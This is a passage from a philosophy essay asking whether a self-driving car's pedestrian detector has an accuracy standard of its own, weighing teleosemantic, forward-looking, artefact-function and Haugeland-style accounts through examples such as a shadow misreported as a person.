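Shea includes design because some robust outcomes have no other source. Someone could build a robot that finds its way to a power supply from anywhere in a building and then uses the energy to blow itself up, and feedback would be unlikely to stabilise that behaviour. But he sets design aside when he explains where meaning ultimately comes from, since a design function depends on what the designer had in mind. Design and feedback both give grounds for attributing a task function to the detector, because its engineers meant it to mark people and feedback shaped it to do so. If feedback is enough by itself,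 the function doesn't depend on anyone's present intentions.

One of Shea's examples suggests that a learned function need not belong to the engineers just because they chose the feedback. A volunteer in an experiment learns to press F when one image appears and J when another does, because the right key earns points that she can exchange for money. The experimenter decided which key was right, but the disposition is still the volunteer's, and her past rewards explain why she has it. Shea adds that we can explain this without explaining why money works as a reward.

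One might object that the volunteer wants the money, whereas the network gains nothing from a low loss. Shea's definition doesn't mention wanting, so anyone who thinks this difference matters has to add a condition to it. But a condition that requires wanting would also exclude bacteria, which the definition covers because they tumble away from harmful chemicals, and which presumably don't want anything. Bacteria do still differ from a detector, since tumbling helps them stay alive, while a detector doesn't keep itself in existence by finding people.

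Shea regards both biological function and the content of unconscious mental states as descriptive categories, and he doesn't claim that task functions are norms in any strong sense. But he allows that a system can malfunction, and that it can keep a task function it can no longer perform. That is enough to give a module an accuracy norm in the weak sense in which a damaged pineal gland falls short of a norm, provided that the module's task really is to be accurate about people.

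### What the loss rewards

To find out whether it is, we need to know exactly what training rewards. Take all the image patches that are identical to a given patch *x*. The detector has to give them all the same score *p*. Let *q* be the probability, in the training data, that such a patch has the label 1. The expected log loss for such a patch is then

*E*(*p*) = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

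Differentiating with respect to *p* gives the slope

d*E*/d*p* = −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = (*p* − *q*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

The denominator is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.7, for example, the expected loss is 0.61 for a score of 0.7, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 0.76 for a score of 0.9. The same argument applies to each kind of patch separately, so a network flexible enough to give each patch its best score would output the probability of the label given the input, P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

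This result concerns how images are labelled, not whether they show people. Suppose that a certain kind of silhouette at dusk is a person 60 per cent of the time, and that annotators label 95 per cent of the real people and 20 per cent of the other shapes as people. The probability that such a silhouette is labelled a person is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.65. A detector that gave these silhouettes the true probability of 0.6 would have a higher expected loss than one that gave them 0.65.

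Perfect annotators would close that gap, but the objective would still reward matching the labels only under the training distribution, which is not the same as matching the world. If the training photographs come from busy city streets, 90 of every 100 such silhouettes may be people, so 0.9 is the best possible score in training. On an empty country road, where only 10 of every 100 may be people, the same score is far too confident. The loss sets no target for patches that never occur in the training data.

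The training objective also doesn't require the detector to decide whether a person is present. A detector that scores these silhouettes perfectly in the city will still give 0.9 to the one in ten that is a shadow. After training, somebody chose a threshold above which a score counts as "person". A shadow's score of 0.9 is accurate if it means that nine in ten city silhouettes like this are people, but inaccurate if it means that a person is there, with 0.9 as a measure of confidence. The loss is the same under both interpretations.

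One response is to let the objective define accuracy. Balduzzi (2015), in *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, takes the meaning of an output to be the set of inputs that produce it. An output can't be wrong about a set that it defines, so he assesses accuracy by comparing the whole function with the ideal solution to an optimisation problem. He calls a function a representation if it is a local solution to such a problem. Engineers can use this notion, but a detector could come very close to the ideal for a set of badly labelled photographs, and its accuracy would be excellent by this measure.

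### Labels as a channel

A teleosemanticist can reply that labels are only the channel through which the presence of people shaped the detector. Shea says that when a macaque learns to reach for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly, so getting the grape is the function. Applied strictly to the detector, this test seems to favour matching the label, since the match directly affects the weights. But the macaque also learns through a signal, because its brain reacts to the taste of the grape long before the sugar benefits it. If its function is still to get the grape, the detector's function may likewise be to detect people rather than to match labels.

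A weight that responds to legs lowers the loss over thousands of photographs because people have legs, and the people in the photographs also prompted the annotators to write "person". If we left out the people, we could not explain why those pixels and those labels went together.

This reasoning works as long as the annotators are mostly right. Occasional labelling mistakes don't affect it, because Shea doesn't count accidental benefits that have no systematic explanation. But suppose the annotators regularly mark shop-window mannequins as people. The mannequins then help to explain why the weights are as they are, and training gives the detector the function of marking both people and mannequins. When the detector reports a mannequin as a person, it is doing what training selected it to do, even though everyone at the car company would call the report an error.

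### Who used the output?

Millikan's theory looks to the consumer instead, and to the conditions behind its past successes.

The detector's consumer on the road is the planner, but if engineers trained the detector alone, there was no planner during training. Only the training procedure used the score, and it counted the score as successful when it agreed with the label. Engineers could instead train the detector and planner together, rewarding drives on which the car stopped for obstacles and otherwise kept moving. The output might then represent something to brake for. Reporting a "person" where there was only a shadow would still be an error, but reporting one where a cow was standing would not. If programmers write the planner by hand and connect it afterwards, it has no past successes that could settle what the output represents.

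*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general form of this difficulty. According to the paper, teleosemantics explains what determines the content of states in a system that already has an organised use for them. Selection for the right use can't explain how such a system arises in the first place, because it takes the organised use for granted. Engineers supplied the detector's organisation before training began, when they decided that the last number the network computes would serve as a score for people.

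A consumer-based analysis can also yield surprisingly modest contents. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies one to an algorithm that assigns each word an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. Mallory concludes that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. The embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear, so the embedding of "dog" describes the word's contexts rather than dogs themselves.

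By the same reasoning, the output of a detector trained separately from the planner might describe how annotators label patches of this kind. It could also be a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes and directs, since in the car it makes the planner brake. If so, its descriptive function comes from the annotators and its directive function from whoever connected the brakes.

### From text to cameras

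Most philosophers who apply teleosemantics to AI write about language models, networks that developers first train to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, start from a puzzle of Stevan Harnad's. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. A network trained on text seems to be in the same position, except that it has vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

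The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to refer to something outside language. The state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text meets the causal condition indirectly, since people who have seen dogs write about them. For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers reward answers for being helpful and factually accurate. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, so internal states that persist because they helped produce accurate answers have the function of carrying information about the world.

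Goldstein and Levinstein argue more tentatively that training a model to predict text can sometimes be enough. They describe the best-known evidence, an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate classifier given only the model's internal activity, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they edited the activity that the probe had picked out, the model's predicted moves changed as if the board had changed. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that training a model to do one thing can select for representations of something else that help it do that.

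This idea carries over to perception better than the appeal to fine-tuning does. The loss rewards only matching the label, but a network may match it by tracking people. Some of its internal states would then have the function of carrying information about people, even though the loss never measured whether anyone was there. The Othello result gives this limited support, because the list of moves fully determines the board position, while an image often doesn't settle whether a shape is a person, and simpler cues may predict the label almost as well. Only experiments on trained vision networks can show whether they track people or rely on those cues.

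In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams also lists Butlin among the philosophers who think that supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and reinforcement learning (training with rewards) can give a system functions. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, draw on a broader externalist tradition, in which meaning depends partly on things outside the system. Neither approach requires the system to perceive anything.

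A perception module meets the causal condition more directly than a language model, because light from the person reaches the camera. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels. In the 2023 version, they suggest that some text-only models may succeed where models trained on both images and text fail. A model trained on both can learn by predicting whether an image and a caption were paired in its training data. To do this, it must learn what people tend to write under pictures, which may or may not require it to track what is in them.

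The supervised detector has a better claim to the function of representing accurately, because its annotators were answering a question about who was in the picture. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the most interesting cases among vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which developers train on images, language, the robot's own joint positions and records of its movements. They argue that some of the internal states in such models persist because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way". A robot that misjudges where a cup is will close its gripper on air, regardless of how anyone labelled the scene. But if the training only rewards copying recorded movements, the target is a record that people made, as the detector's labels were.

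They also raise the possibility that such systems have contents that don't match human concepts. The detector's state might stand for a category that no language has a word for, one that includes most people, a few mannequins and the occasional shadow. It could then misrepresent things, but we would have trouble saying when.

### Content and correction

Dretske looked to the past to explain what a representation is about, but Buckner's forward-looking theory appeals to how the representation's owner would correct it. Suppose that a representation *N* now indicates a cluster of features *F* in an environment *E*. Its content is whatever property *F*+ the owner's error-correction learning, when it works properly, makes *N* systematically likely to come to indicate better in *E*, if *N* changes at all.

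An animal might mistake a plastic decoy for a duck. From past experience it expects quacking and feathers, and when they fail to appear, it gives more weight to quacking next time, without being told that there was no duck. If such corrections reliably make its state track ducks more closely, the state was about ducks all along, and the decoy fooled it. Buckner's slogan is that if you can fool me indefinitely, the fault lies with my contents. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets indefinitely, for example, never corrects itself in this way, so its state lacks such specific content.

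A frozen detector resembles the frog, since it would report the same shadow every evening. Retraining it on new labels wouldn't help, because Buckner excludes supervised learning from his theory on the grounds that it needs a programmer or an oracle "to perform the very semantic work that needs explaining". He turns instead to networks that learn by predicting their own input. His main example, a model of the hippocampus by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers, predicts the next state of a stream of sensory information, compares the prediction with what arrives and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input layer, so it can't memorise everything and has to group things that predict the same results.

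If a car kept learning from its own camera in this way and took the shadow for a person, it would predict that the shape would look upright as the car got closer, but the next few frames would show it lying flat. Taken singly, these errors are about camera images, which is why the tracking software's failed prediction didn't seem to be an error about people. Buckner's theory connects the two kinds of error. Over time, errors about images push the system's states towards indicating whatever in its surroundings makes the images predictable, and people are a stable source of features that occur together. The states might still come to represent "solid upright body" rather than "person", if mannequins and people look alike from a passing car. Buckner also assigns this kind of content to whole agents, so the car itself would be in error, as on Burge's view.

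Shea gives two reasons for preferring history. Almost any output would be stabilised by some lucky series of events, so a forward-looking theory risks attributing far too many functions. And an outcome's likely future stability can't explain why a system produces it now. Buckner largely avoids the first problem by considering only the most likely course of one learning process in one environment. He answers the second by pointing out that each correction depends on comparing a present prediction with present input, so the future doesn't have to cause anything. The content serves his purpose, which is to help us predict how the animal will change.

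This dependence on environment has an odd consequence for machines. Suppose the artist's gallery contains moving shadows but no people, and someone installs the self-correcting system there. From the first day, its most likely corrections lead towards shadows, so on Buckner's theory its states are already about shadows, even though its weights haven't changed. Dennett would welcome this result, which matches what he says about the coin detector in Panama. On a historical theory such as Shea's, the states keep their old function until the system has learned a new one.

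### Selection against what?

Cojocariu accepts that training involves genuine selection but argues that it selects against different failures than natural selection does. A frog whose visual cells fire at shadows goes hungry because of its own mistake. Training preserves whatever internal states help a language model produce text that human raters approve, so the model's connection to the world depends on the raters' knowledge of it. He concludes that teleosemantics works only for creatures already in contact with what they represent, a condition that nobody noticed because all frogs and bees meet it.

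He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is taken away. Past fires helped to cause the text from which a language model learned about fire, but no present fire controls the model's states. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars, where it still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

A pedestrian detector largely escapes this objection. If the person walks out of view, its score falls within a frame or two, whether the detector is on Mars or on Earth. Cojocariu would still object, because he holds that adding a camera to a system that learns from large batches of data does not ground it. He thinks grounding requires a series of encounters that matter to the learner. But this requirement comes from his own account of grounding, and a teleosemanticist who agrees with Shea that feedback is enough need not accept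 it.

The point about borrowed norms is harder to dismiss. An annotator judged that a photograph had someone in it, and the network received that judgment only as the digit 1. A child who learns "green" from her parents also depends on other people's verdicts, and her mistakes are still her own. But she could see green things, and had uses for telling them from other things, before she knew the word, whereas the detector had no sensitivity to people until the annotators' labels began to shape it.

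Some modules learn without human annotators. For example, engineers can train a network to estimate distance from camera images by using a laser rangefinder's readings as labels. If borrowing a standard means relying on someone else's perception, this network's standard isn't borrowed. Someone did choose distance as the thing to learn, but a trainer also chooses what a truffle dog learns to find, and when the dog digs up a stone, we don't usually say it is wrong only by the trainer's standard.

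## The view that the standard comes from designers, deployers and users

A truffle dog could smell and wanted food before anyone trained it, but a pedestrian detector exists only because somebody wanted to detect pedestrians. It is an artefact, and we usually judge artefacts by what people make and use them for. A hammer that can't drive nails is a bad hammer, but hardly anyone would say that this standard belongs to the hammer itself. If the same is true of the detector, its report of the shadow was wrong because engineers built it to report people and drivers rely on it to do so.

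### The case for treating the detector as an artefact

This view offers a simple way to avoid the problem of the frog and the black dot. Philosophers still argue over whether the frog's visual state represents food or small, dark, moving things, because nobody wrote down what that state is for. The detector's engineers did write a specification. If they specified that the output should mark people, the output means "person" and not "upright dark shape of human proportions", so the report of the shadow was false.

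If a detector learned from its annotators to mark shop-window mannequins, then on this view too every such report is an error, as one would expect, because nobody at the car company wanted mannequins marked.

An artefact doesn't need a history of success to have a function. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, points out that Otto Gideon Sundback's first zipper already had the function of binding two edges of cloth, although no zipper had ever done so. Some artefacts, such as amulets against the evil eye, have functions they can never perform. Artiga also mentions bug zappers, which people hang up to reduce the number of mosquitoes, although there is some evidence that they increase it.

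According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), deployed AI systems often do not work, and scholars and policymakers tend to discuss their ethics without first asking whether they work. Suppose a company sells a camera that is meant to tell from drivers' faces whether they are drunk, and its reports are no better than guesses. The camera has no past successes on which a theory could base a standard, yet it plainly fails at something, because the company sold it to detect drunkenness.

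### Borrowed meaning

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind about machine outputs. It argues that when a thermostat displays the sentence "The temperature is 70.3 F", the thermostat displays a truth, even though it has no intentions, because people designed it to state truths about the temperature.

The essay also shows how a general purpose can cover a case that nobody had in mind. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends messages to "Samuel". No employee is thinking of either man, but each message refers to only one of them, because the bank and its customers have a standing intention that such messages refer to particular people. The essay calls this collective intentionality, a term from the philosopher John Searle. Likewise, no engineer thought about the stretch of road where the shadow fell, but the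 engineers' general intention covers whatever road the camera faces.

Searle is the best-known defender of the view that whatever meaning a computer's states appear to have lies in the minds of the people who program it, give it inputs and interpret its outputs. He thought this borrowed meaning was real. A French sentence really means something, though only because people use French, whereas a lawn that we call thirsty doesn't want anything. On this view, the output "person" can be false in the same way as a sentence in a newspaper.

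Searle also denied that computation is an objective feature of unconscious brain processes, a view that Bolender's *Real Algorithms* sets out to rebut. If Searle's view applied to the detector, its chip would only move electric charge around until somebody treated certain voltages as numbers, and one of those numbers as a score for people.

A more modest version of this view concerns what a computation is for. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, surveys whether we can describe an algorithm purely as a procedure or must also mention a purpose in the world. The fact that a complete list of the detector's multiplications and additions wouldn't mention people doesn't by itself show that the detector's meaning comes from its designers, deployers or users, since a complete physical description of a frog's retina wouldn't mention flies either. Searle needs the further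 premise that brains give rise to meaning of their own and that running a program does not.

### How parts inherit a function

The idea of borrowed meaning fits the detector's final output, because somebody decided that this number would be the score for people. It fits the rest of the network less well, because there may be thousands of units between the camera and the output that no engineer designed or labelled, including the one that responds to leg-like shapes. If a unit gets its meaning from the people who interpret it, that unit has no meaning until somebody discovers it.

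Iwan Williams takes up a version of this problem in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper on the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's July 2026 conference. Williams argues against Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). As Williams reports Hurshman's argument, the parts of an opaque neural network have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. An engineer who fits a spring to a door believes that the spring will pull the door shut, but no engineer had a belief like that about the leg unit.

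Williams replies by extending deployment functions from whole systems to their parts. A component has the deployment function to *F* if it contributes to the system's deployment function by *F*-ing, whether or not anyone has beliefs about the component. Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, so Williams argues that forming the plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, if engineers want the detector to mark people and the leg unit helps by responding to legs, then responding to legs is its function, even if nobody ever discovers the unit.

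This definition separates functions from side effects, which the definition of role functions could not do. Nobody deployed the car to brake for shadows, so the leg unit's response to shadows serves no deployment function.

It also means that deployers can give a module an accuracy norm without caring about accuracy. The carmaker, for example, wants only to keep injuries and complaints low. If the detector helps prevent injuries by carrying information about where people are, then carrying that information is its function, even though the company would have been just as satisfied to prevent injuries in some other way.

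The concrete example only partly answers Hurshman, because it shows that a part can do something useful that its makers know nothing about, but not that its function comes from their intentions. Roman builders presumably kept using their recipe because the harbour walls lasted, and the walls lasted because of the plates. A historical theory can therefore give the minerals the same function without mentioning anyone's intentions. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to imagine the first wall built from the recipe. On Williams's definition, the minerals in that wall have a function from the day they formed plates, while on a historical theory they acquire one only later. Our intuitions about that wall are much less firm.

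The comparison also fails when we ask what the leg unit represents. Chemists can tell us what the minerals do, but we can describe the leg unit as carrying information about legs or about upright bars, and both descriptions fit every success. This is because the unit responds to pairs of upright bars, and whenever it helps the car to mark a person, those bars are legs. The specification settled what the final output was meant to mark, but it doesn't cover the leg unit, so the frog problem arises again for units inside the network.

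Hurshman's argument, as Williams reports it, does not apply to the final output, because the engineers do have beliefs about that. Someone who only wants to know whether the report at dusk was wrong can therefore appeal to the engineers' intentions without settling the dispute about hidden units.

### Three tests

Williams proposes three tests for any notion of function meant to explain what the internal states of AI systems represent. The notion should set a norm, allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to the explanations researchers actually give. Williams grants that etiological functions pass the first two tests, so the case for preferring deployment functions depends on the third.

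The norm comes from the system as a whole. Because the car is supposed to brake for people, a part that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning and not merely playing a different role. The contribution has to be characteristic because, if a part had a function only while it was contributing, a part that stopped would lose its function and could no longer malfunction, which is Artiga's objection to role functions. A leg unit that usually helps has a characteristic contribution and can sometimes fall short of it. But if a storage fault corrupted the unit in one car before it left the factory, that unit has never contributed, so we can call it broken only by comparing it with the working copies in other cars.

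Williams says that a component with the function of carrying information about something misrepresents when it fails to carry that information. That seems both too broad and too narrow. If the chip overheats and the detector produces no output, it carries no information about people, but it hasn't given a false report. And a false report may still carry information in the usual statistical sense. Suppose people appear in 2 per cent of the image patches that the detector examines, and in 95 per cent of those it marks "person". This type of output raises the probability that a person is present from 0.02 to 0.95, even when the shape is a shadow.

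To fix this, we have to say what each output is supposed to occur with. If "person" is supposed to occur only when a person is there, then giving that output for a shadow is a misrepresentation, but giving no output isn't. Teleosemanticists who speak of carrying information need a similar addition, so the problem is no reason to prefer either view.

Williams applies the test of relevance to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. Researchers in this field want to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better. They mostly ask how a component helps with the task people now use the model for, regardless of the role training may have stabilised. An engineer investigating the false stop would examine the weights now in the car, and would look for the same fault if those weights had arisen by accident.

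Training history can still help that engineer explain why a detector trained on city streets is too confident on a country road. Williams can accept this, because facts about training can explain a failure without determining what counts as one.

Harmful states are a harder case for Williams. Suppose one of the detector's internal states varies with skin tone and lowers the scores of darker-skinned pedestrians. An interpretability researcher would want to say that the network represents skin tone and misses people as a result. But the state makes the detector worse at finding people, so it contributes nothing to the deployment function, and on Williams's definition it doesn't have the function of carrying information about skin tone. Training might have given it that function if the annotators overlooked darker-skinned pedestrians more often, because the state would then have helped to predict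 the annotators' labels and training would have kept it for that reason.

Williams could reply that the researcher needs only the correlation between the state and skin tone, not a representation in any richer sense. That may be true, but Williams would then be conceding that deployment functions don't give content to some of the states that matter most to a researcher trying to reduce harmful behaviour. Reducing such behaviour was one of the aims that were supposed to favour deployment functions.

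### Intention and copying

Philosophers also disagree about what gives ordinary artefacts their functions. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes theories that base function on designers' intentions, users' practices and goals, a history of selection and use, or a part's role in a larger system, like a spam filter's role in an email system. Williams combines several of these theories, holding that people's intentions and uses determine the function of the whole, while the parts get their functions from their roles within it.

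Artiga combines intention with history. A theory based on intention alone misses what sociologists call latent functions. A totem pole may have the function of strengthening a group's identity even if nobody in the group intends it to. A theory based on history alone misses Sundback's first zipper. On Artiga's Dual-Aspect Theory, an effect *F* of an artefact is a paradigm case of function if and only if it meets two conditions:

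- The artefact belongs to a type that people have reproduced at least partly because things of that type did *F*.
- Somebody with control over the artefact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for *F*.

Meeting either condition is probably enough for an effect to be a function, but an effect that meets only one is a marginal case. Driving nails meets both conditions for a hammer. The amulet's protection against the evil eye meets only the condition about intention, and the totem pole's effect on the group meets only the condition about reproduction. Artiga treats all three as the same kind of function and compares the marginal cases to penguins, which are birds but not central examples of birds.

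Reproduction in this sense doesn't require competition. Artiga thinks an umbrella would have the same function even if no other model had ever existed, because manufacturers copy umbrellas for keeping people dry, not for outperforming rivals. This account suits software well. Suppose a carmaker tests a single trained network, finds that it marks people reliably and copies it into a hundred thousand cars. Marking people is then a paradigm function of each copy. It was a marginal function of the prototype, because at that point the carmaker only intended the network to mark people.

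The history that counts here is that of copying, not training. Training changed the weights according to how well the scores matched the annotators' labels, whereas the carmaker copied the detector because of how it performed on test drives. A habit of reporting mannequins might survive both processes if the test drivers never passed a shop window. But the habit would not help explain why the company made copies, so it would not become a function.

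Artiga's theory also explains why the unit corrupted at the factory is broken. The company reproduced that type of unit because such units responded to legs, so this one has the function of responding to legs even though it has never done so.

Suppose the carmaker goes bankrupt, and one of its cars is left in a scrapyard with its camera still running. A tarpaulin flaps, and the detector outputs "person". Nobody wants anything from the detector any more, but people did copy it because it marked people. By Artiga's condition about reproduction, the output therefore still fails to meet a standard, though only a marginal one. A standard that still applies when nobody cares about the output looks like the detector's own. But it began with people's choices, because, as Artiga notes, artefacts, unlike organisms, don't usually copy themselves and so need an agent to reproduce them.

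### When the use changes

If the current use sets the standard, the detector's report of a shadow becomes correct in the artist's gallery. The system can still make errors there, such as leaving the lamp dark when a human-shaped shadow crosses the wall. The leg unit's function also changes, because responding to shadows used to hinder the system and now helps it.

On Williams's definition, a system has a deployment function if people design, deploy *or* use it for something. Engineers designed the detector in the gallery to mark people, and the artist uses it to mark shadows. Taken literally, the definition therefore gives the detector two functions, and its output is wrong by one and right by the other. Williams's appeal to the tasks that people currently use a model for suggests that the artist's purpose should take priority, but the definition itself doesn't rank the two.

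Another possibility is that the move to the gallery creates a new artefact. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, describes an account on which an artefact's identity depends on what people designed it to do and on its social setting. Two artefacts with the same technical function can then differ in identity because people in different settings expect different things of them and judge them by different standards. A carmaker and a department store might run identical software to find people, one to avoid hitting them and the other to count customers. On this account they have two artefacts, which explains why they apply two standards. But an engineer may want to ask why the same detector did well in the shop and badly on the road, and on this account it isn't the same detector.

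A new use may also take time to displace an old one. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) discusses philosophers who treat law as a kind of artefact and distinguish its design function from its use function. Even those who more or less equate an artefact's proper function with its design function accept that use can eventually determine the proper function instead. For example, according to Artiga, Spencer Silver was trying to develop a super-strong adhesive, but nobody now thinks a Post-it note is defective because it peels off easily.

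If the artist borrows the detector for one evening, we may want to say that it is still a pedestrian detector, put to an unusual use. After ten years and several hundred copies in galleries, it would be stubborn to keep saying so. The change in function has no exact date, so for a while there may be no definite answer to whether the detector's response to a shadow is an error. Biological functions also change gradually, and few people conclude from this that organs have no functions.

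Not every decision about what a thing is for changes the standard. Artiga imagines sitting in his living room and deciding that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest. His decision doesn't change the tower's function, because he has no control over the tower. A carmaker does control its detector, but it can change the detector's function only for the future. If it announced after the false stop that the detector had always been for marking person-shaped things, the announcement would be untrue, and the output at dusk would still be an error.

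### When designer, deployer and user want different things

So far the engineers, the carmaker and the driver have all wanted roughly the same thing, but their aims can differ. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that a system's training objective may differ from its deployment objective, which may differ from the institution's objective and from what users intend.

Suppose a supplier builds the detector to mark people. A carmaker buys it to signal the brakes when there is anything of roughly human size that the car shouldn't hit. A driver uses the recordings from her parked car to check whether anyone has come to her front door. When a cow blocks the road and the detector outputs "person", the supplier's engineers log an error, but the carmaker got what it wanted. When a postman walks past the driveway without turning in, the output "person" is correct for the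 supplier but a false alarm for the driver.

One response is that each output is right or wrong only relative to a purpose. The same output can then be right for the supplier and wrong for the driver without contradiction. People at work often talk this way, as when an engineer closes a customer's complaint as "working as intended". But Williams wants functions to explain what internal states represent. If each party's purpose gives the output a different function, the output means "person", "something to brake for" and "visitor" all at once, and calling it false is incomplete unless we say relative to whose purpose.

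We could instead say that the output means "person" for everybody, and that the parties disagree only about when a false report matters. The carmaker doesn't mind a false report about a cow, because the car had to stop anyway. The output then has a single accuracy condition, and this is the more natural description of the cow case. In the gallery, however, it implies that the artist's lamp comes on because of a false but convenient report.

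Defenders of the view must therefore choose whether an output's meaning depends on its use or on the supplier's specification. In the first case, an output with several uses has several meanings. In the second, a new use changes which errors people care about but not which outputs are errors.

All three parties meet Artiga's requirement of control, so it does not rank them. The supplier can retrain the network, the carmaker can decide what it is connected to, and the driver can switch it off. Artiga understands control so broadly that moving an object, or deliberately leaving it alone, can be enough. His theory implies that a function is less central when the parties' intentions diverge, but it does not specify whose intention prevails. In the case of Post-it notes, he gives more weight to the users and to what explains why the notes are copied. By that measure, the carmaker has a strong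 claim if the supplier keeps making copies of the network because the carmaker's brakes work well with them.

Collective intentionality can supply a standard only where the parties agree. The supplier, the carmaker and the driver may share an intention that the detector should respond to a person standing in front of the car, but they have no shared intention about whether it should respond to a cow.

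The person crossing the road at dusk depends on the detector more than anyone, but she has no say under any of these proposals, because she didn't design it, doesn't deploy or use it, and has no control over it. Her interests set a standard for it only if one of the other parties adopts them, perhaps because the law requires it. If the supplier, the carmaker and the driver all wanted a detector only for obstacles big enough to damage the car, a detector that failed to report a small child would have made no mistake by their standard, though we could blame all three of them.

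## Views on which machine perception has no accuracy standard of its own

Some philosophers hold that a standard belongs to a system only if success and failure matter to that system. A car's pedestrian detector has no wants and loses nothing when it reports a shadow as a person, although the supplier, the carmaker and the driver all want something from it. Anyone who accepts that requirement will probably conclude that the detector has no accuracy norm of its own. One can also approach that conclusion by defining perception as becoming ready to act on a thing, rather than as getting it right.

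### Functioning properly and getting things right

The philosopher John Haugeland distinguished functioning properly as a carrier of information from getting things right. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain 2021) describes his argument but rejects its conclusion. Suppose a species of bird eats butterflies, and most of the poisonous ones in its surroundings are yellow. The birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow and stops them from attacking. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also triggers it, although butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. A bird that didn't react to yellow would be abnormal for its species. But every healthy bird avoids the striped butterflies, so Haugeland thought biology gives us no grounds for saying that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, only that their detection mechanism has a limitation.

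If a damaged chip made one car's detector report a person in every frame, that detector would be malfunctioning compared with the other copies. But every undamaged copy would have reported the shadow at dusk as a person, so if Haugeland is right, a standard of proper functioning can't make that report a mistake.

A teleosemanticist would object that not everything that triggers the mechanism in a normal bird helps determine its function. Avoiding yellow butterflies kept birds alive, whereas avoiding striped ones only made them miss meals and so doesn't explain why they have the mechanism.

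Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, also thinks Haugeland overlooked a kind of mistake. Suppose an optical illusion makes her see ten steps outside her house when there are twelve, and she falls. Her eyes and brain may have worked as they should, yet she misrepresented the steps. She says a healthy bird makes a similar mistake when it refuses a rare harmless yellow butterfly, and she calls this mindless misrepresentation. She thinks biology can't explain culpable error. Suppose a trained logician knows London is larger than Paris and Paris is larger than St. Louis, but asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask him for his reasons, and he should have done better.

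The detector's report would be a mindless misrepresentation, since nobody can ask the detector for its reasons. But for Toribio, success in foraging is what makes the bird's signal right. By that measure, the report was wrong because the car stopped for nothing. Haugeland could agree that this was a practical failure and still ask what made it a failure of accuracy.

His own answer is that conflicting findings reveal mistakes. He developed this idea in *Truth and Rule-Following*. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a paper about that essay, gives the example of someone who takes a distant animal for a deer and then, from closer up, for a cow. The two findings conflict only if she holds that deer don't turn into cows and won't drop that principle as soon as it causes trouble. If she sticks to it, several later sightings of a cow can together show that the first sighting was wrong.

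Engineers could write a similar principle into the car's tracking software, for example that people don't flatten onto the road as a car approaches. The software would then discard the report of a person once the shadow turned out to be flat. It would apply the principle without fail, but Haugeland wouldn't call that commitment. As he told Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), a scientist has to "give a damn" about conflicts between theory and observation. Science also needs people who will face giving up a whole theory if the conflicts persist. He added that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. *Haugeland’s understanding* (2025) extends the idea to large language models, arguing that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible.

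This condition excludes more than machines, since Haugeland thought that, as far as we know, only human beings have the kind of intentionality that requires such responsibility. A frog never faces giving up a theory, so its perceptions would fail his condition, just as the detector's outputs do. Mann and Pain add that Haugeland never rules out that commitment is itself a matter of function, perhaps one that comes from learning or cultural evolution.

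It is also doubtful that commitment secures objectivity even for people. Suppose we discovered that all cats had always been robots. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that Haugeland would have to say there had never been any cats, because he treats principles such as "cats are animals" as fixing what counts as a cat. It seems more natural to say that we had been wrong about cats. If the principles can't be mistaken, holding on to them looks more like keeping to a convention than answering to the facts.

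### Who does the correcting?

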